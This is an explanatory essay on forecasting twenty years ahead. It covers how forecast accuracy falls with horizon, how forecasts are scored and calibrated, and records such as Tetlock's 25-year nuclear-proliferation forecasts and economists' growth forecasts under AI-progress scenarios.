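# Forecasting two decades ahead: uncertain timing, scenario classes and conditional plans

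## What a long-range forecast is, and the claim to be tested

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, and its horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. The horizon that counts as long-range depends on the subject. For weather, the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *long-range forecast* sets the threshold at seven days. For politics, economics and technology, ten years is a common choice, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses it in its 2019 review of old predictions, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. There is no settled rule, however, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues call the existing definitions "conveniently elastic" in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

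Twenty years is long-range by all of these standards. A technology that would remake the economy might or might not exist by then, an uncertainty that mostly doesn't affect forecasts for next year. Some people conclude that planners looking that far ahead shouldn't rely on a single prediction, and would do better to consider kinds of future and decide in advance what they will do if the technology comes. This argument combines factual claims about forecasting with advice about planning, and stating it precisely requires defining some terms.

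### The same question at two horizons

Forecasts of US economic growth in 2027 are close together. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected 2.2%. The year-end outlooks from Wall Street firms run from 1.9% to 2.5%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. The median projection of Federal Reserve officials, charted on the FRED Blog, is 2.3%.

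*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) allows an unusually direct comparison between near-term and twenty-year forecasts. Economists forecast average annual growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, and the median forecast was 2.5% for both periods.

The economists' headline growth forecast does not change, but they forecast faster growth if AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a possibility to which they gave 14% on average. In that scenario their median rose to 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s, and the range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer widened from 1.2–5.5% to 1.0–7.0%. Staff of AI companies and AI policy researchers gave a higher median of 5.3% for the late 2040s, with a range of 2.3–9.3%. Because small differences in growth compound, the economists' forecasts imply an economy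 of $54.7 trillion by 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion on their all-things-considered forecast.

Some respondents doubted the question itself, which Wall Street forecasters don't do when they forecast 2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a few of those with the highest growth forecasts wrote that US GDP might no longer be a relevant measure in a radically changed world, or that the United States might no longer exist.

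### The forms a forecast can take

The 2.2% for 2027 is a point forecast, a single value with no statement of uncertainty. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to measure the errors of past forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) does this with the growth forecasts for the years 2005 to 2024 that private and government forecasters released each summer. Their typical error (the root mean square, which weights big misses heavily) was 1.7 percentage points for the current year, 1.8 for the next year and 2.2 for the year after. If future errors resemble past ones, actual growth should fall within that distance of the forecast about 70% of the time. Applying the next-year error to the Philadelphia panel's 2.2% gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 4.0%.

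That band is much wider than the 0.6 points separating the most and least optimistic Wall Street firms. The Federal Reserve notes that its own officials' projections also differ from one another by far less than the size of past forecast errors. Agreement among forecasters is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The error table stops at the third year, so it can't be used to make a comparable correction to a forecast about 2046.

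A forecast of an event that either happens or doesn't is naturally stated as a probability. The Philadelphia Fed panel put the chance that US output would shrink in the third quarter of 2026 at 13.3%, and the chance for the same quarter of 2027 at 20.8%. A full distribution spreads probability over every possible value. The panel divides growth into 11 ranges and gives each a probability, for each year out to 2029. A reader can work out a point forecast, an interval or the probability of a recession year from the distribution, but can't recover the distribution from any of these.

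A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as 3.5% growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. If the condition fails, nobody can judge whether the forecast was right. The 2.5% figure is unconditional, so it covers every possibility, including rapid progress, and combines quite different futures into one number.

A scenario describes one possible course of events, not necessarily a likely one. In the "rapid" scenario that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, for example, autonomous AI researchers shrink years of work to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. People often confuse scenarios with conditional forecasts. The description of the robots is part of the scenario, while the 3.5% is a forecast about one variable within it. Scenarios don't come with probabilities, so the economists had to supply their own, and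 gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

A forecast can be checked only if it is precise enough. Open Philanthropy lists old examples of both precise and vague forecasts. In 1972 somebody predicted a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by the year 2000, which can be compared with the measured value of about 370. In 1964 somebody predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without a number for how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

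For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

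The squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90%. If nine of the ten events happen, the average score is 0.09, which is good. If only seven happen, the average is 0.25, and the forecaster would have done as well by saying 50% every time.

The score also rewards candour. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

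*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or hedging can only make the score worse on average.

Calibration and resolution both lower a Brier score, but they matter differently at long horizons. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. Resolution is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be calibrated and have no resolution. Open Philanthropy's extreme example is a person who says with 50% confidence that a fair coin will come up heads, which is perfectly calibrated but gives the listener no information.

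A made-up example with more moving parts: there are 100 countries, and over the next 25 years the borders of 20 of them will change. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases, is also 20%. One forecaster says 20% for every country. A second forecaster has studied secession movements, and says 60% for 20 of the countries, of which 12 do change, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 change. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster who repeats the base rate scores 0.16 and the one who can tell countries apart scores 0.12. The whole difference is resolution. In general,

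Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the share of events that happened. Here the calibration error is zero for both forecasters, *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.16, and the second forecaster's resolution is 0.04.

Because of the term *b*(1 − *b*), a raw score means little without a baseline. For an event with a 5% base rate, a forecaster who says 5% every time can expect to score 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.25 but takes no insight. Good resolution can also take little insight. Tetlock and colleagues, who scored forecasts of nuclear proliferation, point out that it was easy to rate Pakistan and North Korea as bigger risks than Ireland or Iceland. A fair test needs questions that are neither hopeless nor obvious, and a simple rival method for comparison. In what follows, "skill" means beating such a method.

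All of this works for large sets of forecasts but badly for a single one. If AI progress by 2030 matches the rapid scenario, the economists' 14% will score 0.74; if not, it will score 0.02. Neither score would show whether 14% was the right probability to give in early 2026. Most forecasts about the arrival of a particular technology have this problem, and those with a twenty-year horizon also take twenty years to score.

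### What counts as arrival

A transformative technology is one that would change the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its arrival date is the date it passes a stated threshold of capability or effect. Without a stated threshold, two people can argue about the date while talking about different events.

People have at least three thresholds in mind. The first is capability, when the machine can do the job. The second is adoption, when firms and households widely use it. The third is social effect, when growth, employment or the distribution of wealth visibly changes. These thresholds can be decades apart. Economists explaining their forecasts to Karger and colleagues mentioned electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which existed long before it showed up in productivity figures.

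AI forecasts show how much hangs on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, and explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is probably too neat. The survey has traditionally told respondents to think of feasibility and not adoption on both questions, so part of the 69-year gap may come from asking about whole occupations in one case and tasks in the other. Either way, someone who quotes "the experts' date" without the question attached has left out most of the information. (Both medians had also moved since the survey a year earlier, by 13 and 48 years.)

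Karger and colleagues separated the thresholds more cleanly. They told respondents that the scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay real use. The economists then gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but still forecast 2.5% growth. These forecasts are consistent, because the capability could arrive soon while its economic effect comes late or is small. The researchers found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast the capability would arrive.

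Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist forecasts growth of 3.5% for the late 2040s, which is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Judged by growth alone, the median economist therefore expects a technology that meets a very high standard of capability but never has a transformative effect. Labor force participation does fall a long way in this scenario, from 62% to 55%.

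### The claim, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument about twenty-year forecasts runs like this:

1. Forecasters can answer many short-term questions with skill.
2. Their skill falls as the horizon grows.
3. Over twenty years a transformative technology may or may not arrive, and the outlook splits according to which happens.
4. Planners should therefore reason about scenario classes, meaning sets of possible futures that share a feature which matters for a decision.
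5. They should also prepare responses now, to carry out if and when the technology arrives.

The statements about skill are empirical, and scored records of old forecasts can support or undermine them. They are still disputed, and Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Radical Skeptics think that forecasting world politics quickly becomes quixotic as the horizon grows. Moderate Meliorists accept that accuracy tends to fall but expect the rate to vary widely by topic, with some things staying predictable for decades. People often cite Tetlock's earlier research as proof that forecasting is futile beyond three to five years, but Tetlock and colleagues say it contained no data bearing directly on that point.

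The claim that the outlook splits is also empirical, but it is harder to test because it depends on two conditions. Arrival within twenty years must be a real possibility but not close to certain, and the worlds with and without the technology must differ enough in what the planner cares about that one summary misdescribes both. The growth survey only partly supports the second condition, because the economists' range in the rapid scenario, 1.0% to 7.0%, includes the 2.5% they expect all things considered. A planner who cares about employment might see a sharper divide than one who cares about growth, and the answer may also depend on the threshold chosen for arrival.

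A record of past forecasts cannot by itself justify the advice to reason in scenario classes and prepare in advance. That advice also depends on premises about costs and timing. Sorting futures into classes does not help the planner if the same policy is best in every class. If a response takes a month to put in place and the warning signs come a year ahead, the planner can wait. The advice can also be sound where the forecasting claims fail. For example, insurers know the base rate of fires very well, but fire brigades still train in advance because a brigade cannot be assembled after the alarm goes off.

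## Why accuracy falls as the horizon grows, and where it does not

Most forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows, but some become useless within weeks while others lose little accuracy over decades. The difference depends mainly on what happens to an error after it appears. The error can add to later errors, compound or fade, and sometimes the pattern behind the forecast breaks down.

### Shocks that add up, and trends that were wrong

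A random walk is a quantity that moves by a random amount each year and has no tendency to move back. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation *σ*, their variances add up, and the typical error of a forecast *h* years ahead is

*σ*√*h*.

A 25-year forecast therefore has five times the error of a one-year forecast, and not 25 times, because some of the shocks cancel.

The logarithm of a technology's cost roughly follows a random walk with a steady downward drift, which is how Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled it in *How predictable is technological progress?* For transistors, cost fell by about 39% in a typical year, with yearly shocks of 0.24 on the log scale. Over 20 years, those shocks alone would typically put a forecast off by a factor of 2.9.

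The forecaster also has to estimate the trend, and a mistake there doesn't cancel. If the estimated yearly change is off by *δ*, the forecast is off by *δh* after *h* years. A trend estimated from *m* past yearly changes typically has an error of *σ*/√*m*, so the expected squared error from both sources is

*σ*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The two terms are equal when *h* = *m*, so once the horizon is longer than the record used to estimate the trend, error in that estimate contributes more than the shocks. With only five past changes, a 20-year forecast has a typical error of 10*σ*, compared with about 4.5*σ* from the shocks alone. For transistors, 10*σ* is a factor of 11. Using all 37 yearly changes in Farmer and Lafond's transistor data reduces the typical error to a factor of 3.8.

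Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past date, using only earlier data. The errors grew about as expected, once they adjusted for the tendency of cost changes in neighbouring years to be similar. The test was somewhat generous, though. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

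### Small errors that multiply

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows in proportion to its own size. If it starts at *ε* and doubles every *d* days, then after *h* days it is

*ε* · 2^(*h*/*d*).

If an initial error *ε* doubles every *d* days, a forecast that is useless once the error reaches *E* lasts for *d* · log₂(*E*/*ε*) days. Each halving of the initial error adds only *d* days, so measurements would have to be about a thousand times more accurate to extend the forecast by ten doubling times.

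Weather is the standard example of accuracy falling as the horizon grows. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. A constant doubling time probably understates the problem, because the smallest errors grow fastest. In the paper's own forecasts, errors doubled in about a day at first and only later slowed to doubling every 5.8 days. The paper also cites a 2019 estimate that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecast skill in the mid-latitudes to only about 15 days.

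Vonich and Hakim dispute that two weeks is a hard limit for weather forecasts. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill remained at 33 days. The same starting conditions cut the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day four, so a good part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The experiment shows that starting conditions exist from which a month-long forecast works, but the method needs the later weather to find them, and nobody yet knows how to find them in advance.

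### When the pattern itself changes

The formulas so far assume that the future follows the same process as the past. If the trend shifts by *δ* in year *s*, a forecast made before the shift has an extra error of *δ*(*h* − *s*) in every later year *h*, which more data from before the shift doesn't reduce.

A shift becomes more likely as the horizon grows. If the risk is a constant 3% each year, the chance of at least one shift over twenty years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Forecasters can usually ignore that possibility when forecasting next year, but not when forecasting 2046.

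British productivity growth, for example, slowed after the 2008 financial crisis and did not return to its earlier rate. In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) argue that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, has made large systematic errors since 2010, and they use productivity to demonstrate a correction. Their method adjusts forecasts after an unexpected shift has caused large errors, so it helps forecasters stop repeating a mistake but does not warn them of the next shift.

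Breaks do not always ruin a forecast. Farmer and Lafond found several in their cost data but concluded that they were neither large nor common enough to make the costs unforecastable. Their measured errors include the effects of these breaks, which is reassuring about similar breaks in the future. But past errors would not reflect the effects of a technology that changed the economy more than anything in the record.

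### Forecasts that change the outcome

People react to forecasts, and their reactions can make the forecasts wrong. In November 2026 the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a British think-tank, forecast that UK inflation would stay above the Bank of England's 2% target until late 2030. NIESR expected only one more interest rate rise from the current 4%, but said that getting inflation back to target in the medium term would take a rate of around 5% (The Business Times, *UK inflation to overshoot Bank of England target for next 4 years*, 2026). If the Bank responded by raising rates that far, inflation would probably be lower than forecast, but the forecast would still have been useful.

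A made-up example shows what the forecaster is up against. Suppose inflation would be 4% if nobody reacted, and the central bank takes off half a point for every point by which the published forecast *F* exceeds 2%. Inflation then comes out at

4 − 0.5(*F* − 2).

If a forecaster publishes an inflation forecast of 4%, the central bank reacts and inflation comes in at 3%. The only forecast that would come true is 3.33%, and to find it the forecaster must know how strongly the bank will react. A forecaster can reasonably estimate that for next year, but a twenty-year forecast requires predicting the behaviour of officials who haven't been appointed yet and who may have a different target.

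Accuracy is then a poor test of whether the forecast was worth making. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) treats helping policymakers make good decisions as the main test of a forecast and statistical accuracy as secondary.

### What stays predictable

Some quantities return to an average after a shock. If a fraction *ρ* of a shock survives each year, then *ρ*^*h* of it remains after *h* years. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, estimated *ρ* for many countries. The median was 0.24 for growth in GDP per person, 0.62 for inflation, 0.81 for population growth and 1.00 for long-term interest rates. At these values, after five years almost none of a shock remains in GDP growth per person, about 9% remains in inflation, about 35% in population growth, and all of it in interest rates, which therefore follow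 a random walk.

When shocks fade, the error of a forecast for a single year levels off at *σ*/√(1 − *ρ*²), which for GDP growth is only 3% more than the error for next year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues therefore had a defensible basis for forecasting the same 2.5% growth for the late 2020s and the late 2040s. They had little reason to expect any particular year in the 2040s to differ from the average, unless the average itself changed.

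Averages over many years can be easier still. If the yearly values are independent, the error variance for an average over the next *h* years, estimated from *T* years of data, is

*σ*²(1/*h* + 1/*T*).

With 48 years of data and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in annual growth, the typical error is 2.0 points for next year's growth but only 0.5 points for average growth over the next 25 years, because good and bad years cancel out. For a random walk, the error of a 25-year average is instead about three times the error for next year.

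Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on how persistent a quantity is, which forecasters often don't know. Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026), in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, show that this uncertainty makes even well-constructed forecasts behave as if shocks last longer at long horizons, so they can over-react to recent news. Suppose *ρ* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95. On average, 18% of a shock is then expected to remain after 20 years, nearly all of it because *ρ* might be 0.95. Using the average *ρ* of 0.725 would give 0.2%. The forecaster is right to allow for high persistence, but if *ρ* is actually 0.5, the long-range forecast will have moved much too far.

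A quantity that never returns to an average can also be predictable, provided its shocks are small. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of milk in the United States has yearly shocks of about 0.02. Their formula gives a typical 20-year error of around 10%, compared with the factor of 3.8 for transistors. They found that faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks, so the technologies with the greatest effect on the future may be among the hardest to forecast.

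Populations are predictable for a more physical reason. Everyone who will be over 20 at the end of 2046 is already alive. The number of 40-year-olds then will be

today's 20-year-olds × the share who survive + net migration,

and in a rich country the first part is known quite precisely. This does not carry over to the total population, which also depends on future births. The intervals that Lunsford and West computed for population growth, using only its own past, were supposed to contain 68% of outcomes. With a model in which shocks fade, they contained 67% at 25 years in the median case and 55% at 50, according to the *Online-Only Appendix* (2024) to their paper.

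Other things rarely change. In the earlier made-up example, 20 of 100 countries changed their borders over 25 years, a risk of about 0.9% a year. A forecast of "no change" would be right 99% of the time at one year and 80% of the time at 25, so its accuracy falls slowly. Whether experts can pick out the 20 countries is a harder question.

### A test over 150 years of economic data

Lunsford and West's study is the broadest test of long-range economic forecasting models so far. They used ten variables: growth in GDP per person, labor productivity growth, inflation, money growth, population growth, stock returns, short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and investment as a share of GDP. They had data from 7 to 18 countries for each variable, for a total of 136 series, most starting in the 1870s.

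They compared six models, none of which contains economic theory. One treats every year as an independent draw, another assumes that shocks fade, and a third is a random walk. The other three, developed by the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, extract slow fluctuations from the data and differ in how long they assume shocks last. The most flexible one estimates that duration from the data.

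Each model was fitted to the first 48 years of a series, such as 1871 to 1918, and used to forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. This was then repeated, moving forward a year at a time, with one version keeping all the earlier data and another only the latest 48 years. Each forecast came with an interval that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The test period includes the Depression, the Second World War and the inflation of the 1970s.

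No single model worked for everything. For variables that tend to return to an average, the model with fading shocks and the flexible wave model did best. For interest rates, exchange rates and the investment share, the random walk did. This is how often the intervals contained the outcome, with the range covering the middle half of the series in brackets:

| Horizon | Variables that return to an average (fading-shock model) | Persistent variables (random walk) |
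|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West describe the best models as reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years but found none that was well calibrated at 50. The version published in the *Journal of Econometrics* (Lunsford and West, 2026) has the same conclusion for 10 and 25 years.

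"Reasonably" is a qualified judgment for the persistent variables at 25 years. A quarter of the series had coverage below 39%, and Lunsford and West relied on a check of the whole forecast distribution to call the random walk acceptable. The 136 series also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because consecutive forecasts overlap almost completely and the countries went through many of the same wars and slumps. Each series contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year periods, so the failure at 50 years might partly reflect the small number of periods available for testing.

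### Calibrated, but too wide to use

An interval can be honest and still not help anyone decide. Lunsford and West (2021), in an earlier version with five variables, calculated intervals for US averages over 2021 to 2045 and set them beside the projections of the Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension system. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) picks out the results from the best-performing model for each variable:

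| US average, 2021–2045 | Model forecast | 68% interval | Social Security's low-to-high range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 1.5% | 0.7 to 2.3% | 1.2 to 2.1% |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.5% | 1.0 to 2.0% | 1.2 to 1.9% |
| Inflation | 2.4% | −0.4 to 5.1% | 1.8 to 3.0% |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.0% | −1.7 to 3.7% | 3.3 to 5.1% |

The interval here for average growth over 25 years is 0.8 points either way, narrower than the 1.8 points that the Federal Reserve's past errors imply for next year's growth. But small differences in average growth compound. After 25 years, income per person is 19% higher if growth averages 0.7% a year and 77% higher if it averages 2.3%. These two outcomes could call for quite different pension policies, and there is about a one-in-three chance that growth falls outside the interval.

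The interval for interest rates is worse, running from −1.7% to 3.7%. A government with debt equal to one year's GDP would receive 1.7% of GDP a year from its lenders at the low end and pay them 3.7% at the high end. Lunsford and West themselves doubt that long-term rates could average −1.7% for 25 years. The random walk's central forecast is also just the last observation, the unusually low rate of 2020.

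Narrowing the range requires a judgment from outside the model. An economist at Social Security told Lunsford and West that the agency's trustees thought the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s was unlikely to return. This in effect assumes that the inflation regime has changed permanently. That may be correct, but a model fitted to data from 1973 onward can't confirm it. US inflation reached a four-decade high the year after the trustees published their range, though a 25-year average could still fall within it despite one such period.

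Widening the interval does not solve the problem either. When Lunsford and West applied the random-walk model to variables that return to an average, its 68% intervals contained 98% of outcomes 25 years ahead and were typically 14 times as wide as those of the simplest model.

### Growth forecasts that were too optimistic

Forecasts can also become more biased as the horizon grows. Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, examined the forecasts NIESR made between 1992 and 2023 for up to ten years ahead. The inflation forecasts had no significant bias and beat the statistical benchmarks at nearly all horizons. The growth forecasts were too high on average, by more at longer horizons. They beat the benchmarks mainly in the short to medium term and did worse than them beyond about five years.

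The reversal came at about the same horizon at which the optimism became statistically significant. Dixon therefore suspects that the long-range forecasts still contain useful information, with a bias laid over it. The distinction matters because a forecaster can subtract a stable bias:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

If forecasts are 0.6 points too high on average and scatter by 0.8 points around that, their typical error is 1.0 points. Subtracting 0.6 from every forecast reduces the error to 0.8, even if the forecasters understand the economy no better.

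Crises do not fully explain the weakness. When Dixon left out the major crisis years, NIESR's forecasts were as accurate as those of the most elaborate benchmark, a model that forecasts several series together, but still less accurate than those of a simple model using only past growth.

The correction has not been shown to work on new forecasts, and Dixon proposes it as something to test. The record contains only about three separate decades, and British growth slowed during it. If the bias arose mostly because forecasters took years to accept the slowdown, their error was to project the old trend after a regime change. Forecasters who have since accepted the slowdown would become too pessimistic if they also subtracted the old bias.

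### Is long-range forecasting impossible?

Day-by-day weather becomes unpredictable for practical purposes within weeks, but some quantities can be usefully forecast decades ahead. Simple models gave reasonably calibrated 25-year intervals for growth through a century that included two of the largest economic disruptions on record.

A skeptic can fairly object that this is a weak test of skill, because Lunsford and West's models are the sort of simple rival that a skilled forecaster is supposed to beat. Beyond five years, NIESR's economists didn't beat such a rival on growth. The results show that a measured base rate remains useful at 25 years, but not that expertise improves on it. Technology costs are better evidence of skill. Inflation-adjusted coal prices have had no long-term trend in 150 years, while the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Somebody who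 extrapolates both price histories shows resolution, the ability to tell different cases apart, and not just calibration. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on the variable and on how large an error the user can tolerate. If *E* is the largest tolerable error, the formulas give:

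| What happens to errors | Useful horizon | Effect of halving *σ*, *δ* or *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks add up | (*E*/*σ*)² | Four times as long |
| The trend is wrong | *E*/*δ* | Twice as long |
| Errors multiply | *d* · log₂(*E*/*ε*) | Longer by one doubling time |
| Shocks fade | Unlimited if *E* exceeds *σ*/√(1 − *ρ*²) | May remove the limit |

Better data therefore helps far more with some variables than with others. If an error of a factor of two is acceptable and accumulated shocks are the only source of error, a forecast of transistor costs stays useful for about eight years and a forecast of the cost of milk for about 1,200. The milk figure is not credible, because something would change how people make milk, or whether they drink it, long before then. For slow-moving quantities, a break of that kind usually limits how far ahead a forecast is useful.

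## What the records of past forecasts show

Statistical models like those of Lunsford and West need a long series of past values. Wars, weapons programs and inventions have no such series, so forecasts about them depend on judgment. Researchers have scored only a few collections of long-range judgments, and the results range from 14% correct in one sample of technology forecasts to 76% in another. Much of the spread comes from how the researchers chose and scored the forecasts.

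### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the mid-1980s, when American commentators disagreed bitterly about where the Soviet Union was heading. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, but afterwards nearly everybody felt they had been right.

The project grew to cover about 60 countries, and Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it. In a typical question, the expert gave separate probabilities that a country's GDP growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

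The experts were overconfident. When they were 85% sure of something, it happened about 65–70% of the time. They also struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and on leadership changes, policy and economic indicators they had trouble beating base rates. These are findings about expertise. They don't support the common reading that forecasts are worthless beyond five years, and neither do Tetlock's own scores, which Open Philanthropy reproduces:

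| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

(These figures convert Tetlock's calibration and discrimination scores using the rules of thumb in the book.)

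Experts lost about a fifth of their predictive power at the longer horizon. Non-experts lost less, and their calibration even improved slightly. Tetlock probably contributed to the misreading by writing, in a later book with Dan Gardner, that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Accuracy did move toward chance but remained far from it. The study doesn't show how accurate forecasts are at 20 years, because only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due when it was published.

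### Forecasts a few months ahead

Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The project trained some of them, put some into teams, and weighted recent forecasts and good forecasters more heavily when it combined their answers. It called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

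Most questions had horizons of one to six months, so the project provides little direct evidence about forecasts over decades. But some ran longer, and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the Open Philanthropy review, published a chart of accuracy against horizon. The measure is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 means no skill. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above that and did about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer horizons.

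However, the chart probably mixes two effects. Many tournament questions asked whether something would happen by a fixed date, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would fall from power. If the risk is a steady 5% a month, the chance that he falls within a year is 46%, but with one month left it is only 5%. The question therefore gets easier as the deadline approaches, even if forecasters learn nothing new about Syria.

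### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Tetlock had also asked some forecasters about events up to 25 years away. Few people expected any skill at that range, so the questions were something of an afterthought. They could all be scored by 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then published the results.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

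India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, so five of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon had positive outcomes, a base rate of 12%. Nine of the 40 border questions, or 23%, ended in a change.

The researchers compared the forecasters with a rule that always gives the base rate for the relevant period. That is a tough rival, because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

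| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Over all horizons, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Almost all of the difference came from resolution, on which the experts scored twice as high. At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the others, while non-experts had given 52% and 13%. The experts were also wrong less often when they put the chance of proliferation above 50% (23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts).

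Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science is more developed for proliferation because building a bomb, unlike breaking up a country, depends on well-understood engineering. In one example of good judgment, a forecaster reasoned in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but had strong reasons not to, that nationalism in South Asia would overpower sanctions, and that North Korea was five to ten years away.

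Error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, but not all of this growth reflects lost skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so outcomes vary more, which raises the error of both the forecasters and the base-rate rule. A fairer measure is how far the forecasters' error fell below the rule's. On borders, it was about 36% lower at 10 years and 12% lower at 25. For proliferation experts, the difference shrank from about 67% to 50%. These percentages are rough because the published scores are rounded, but they suggest that after 25 years forecasters had lost most of their skill on borders and kept much of it on proliferation.

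The forecasters also had trouble extending a risk to longer periods. A steady risk of 10% every five years comes to 41% over 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this calculation requires. Proliferation experts came closest to the correct arithmetic.

This study's evidence for expert skill on proliferation is limited because it comes from 15 experts and three countries that changed status, and the five-year result depends on Pakistan alone. Tetlock and colleagues checked how easily different events could have reversed the result. If Iran had built a bomb after 2008, the experts' lead would have been slightly larger. A nuclear war would have counted against the experts, because they had given it an 11% chance over 25 years and non-experts had given it 18%.

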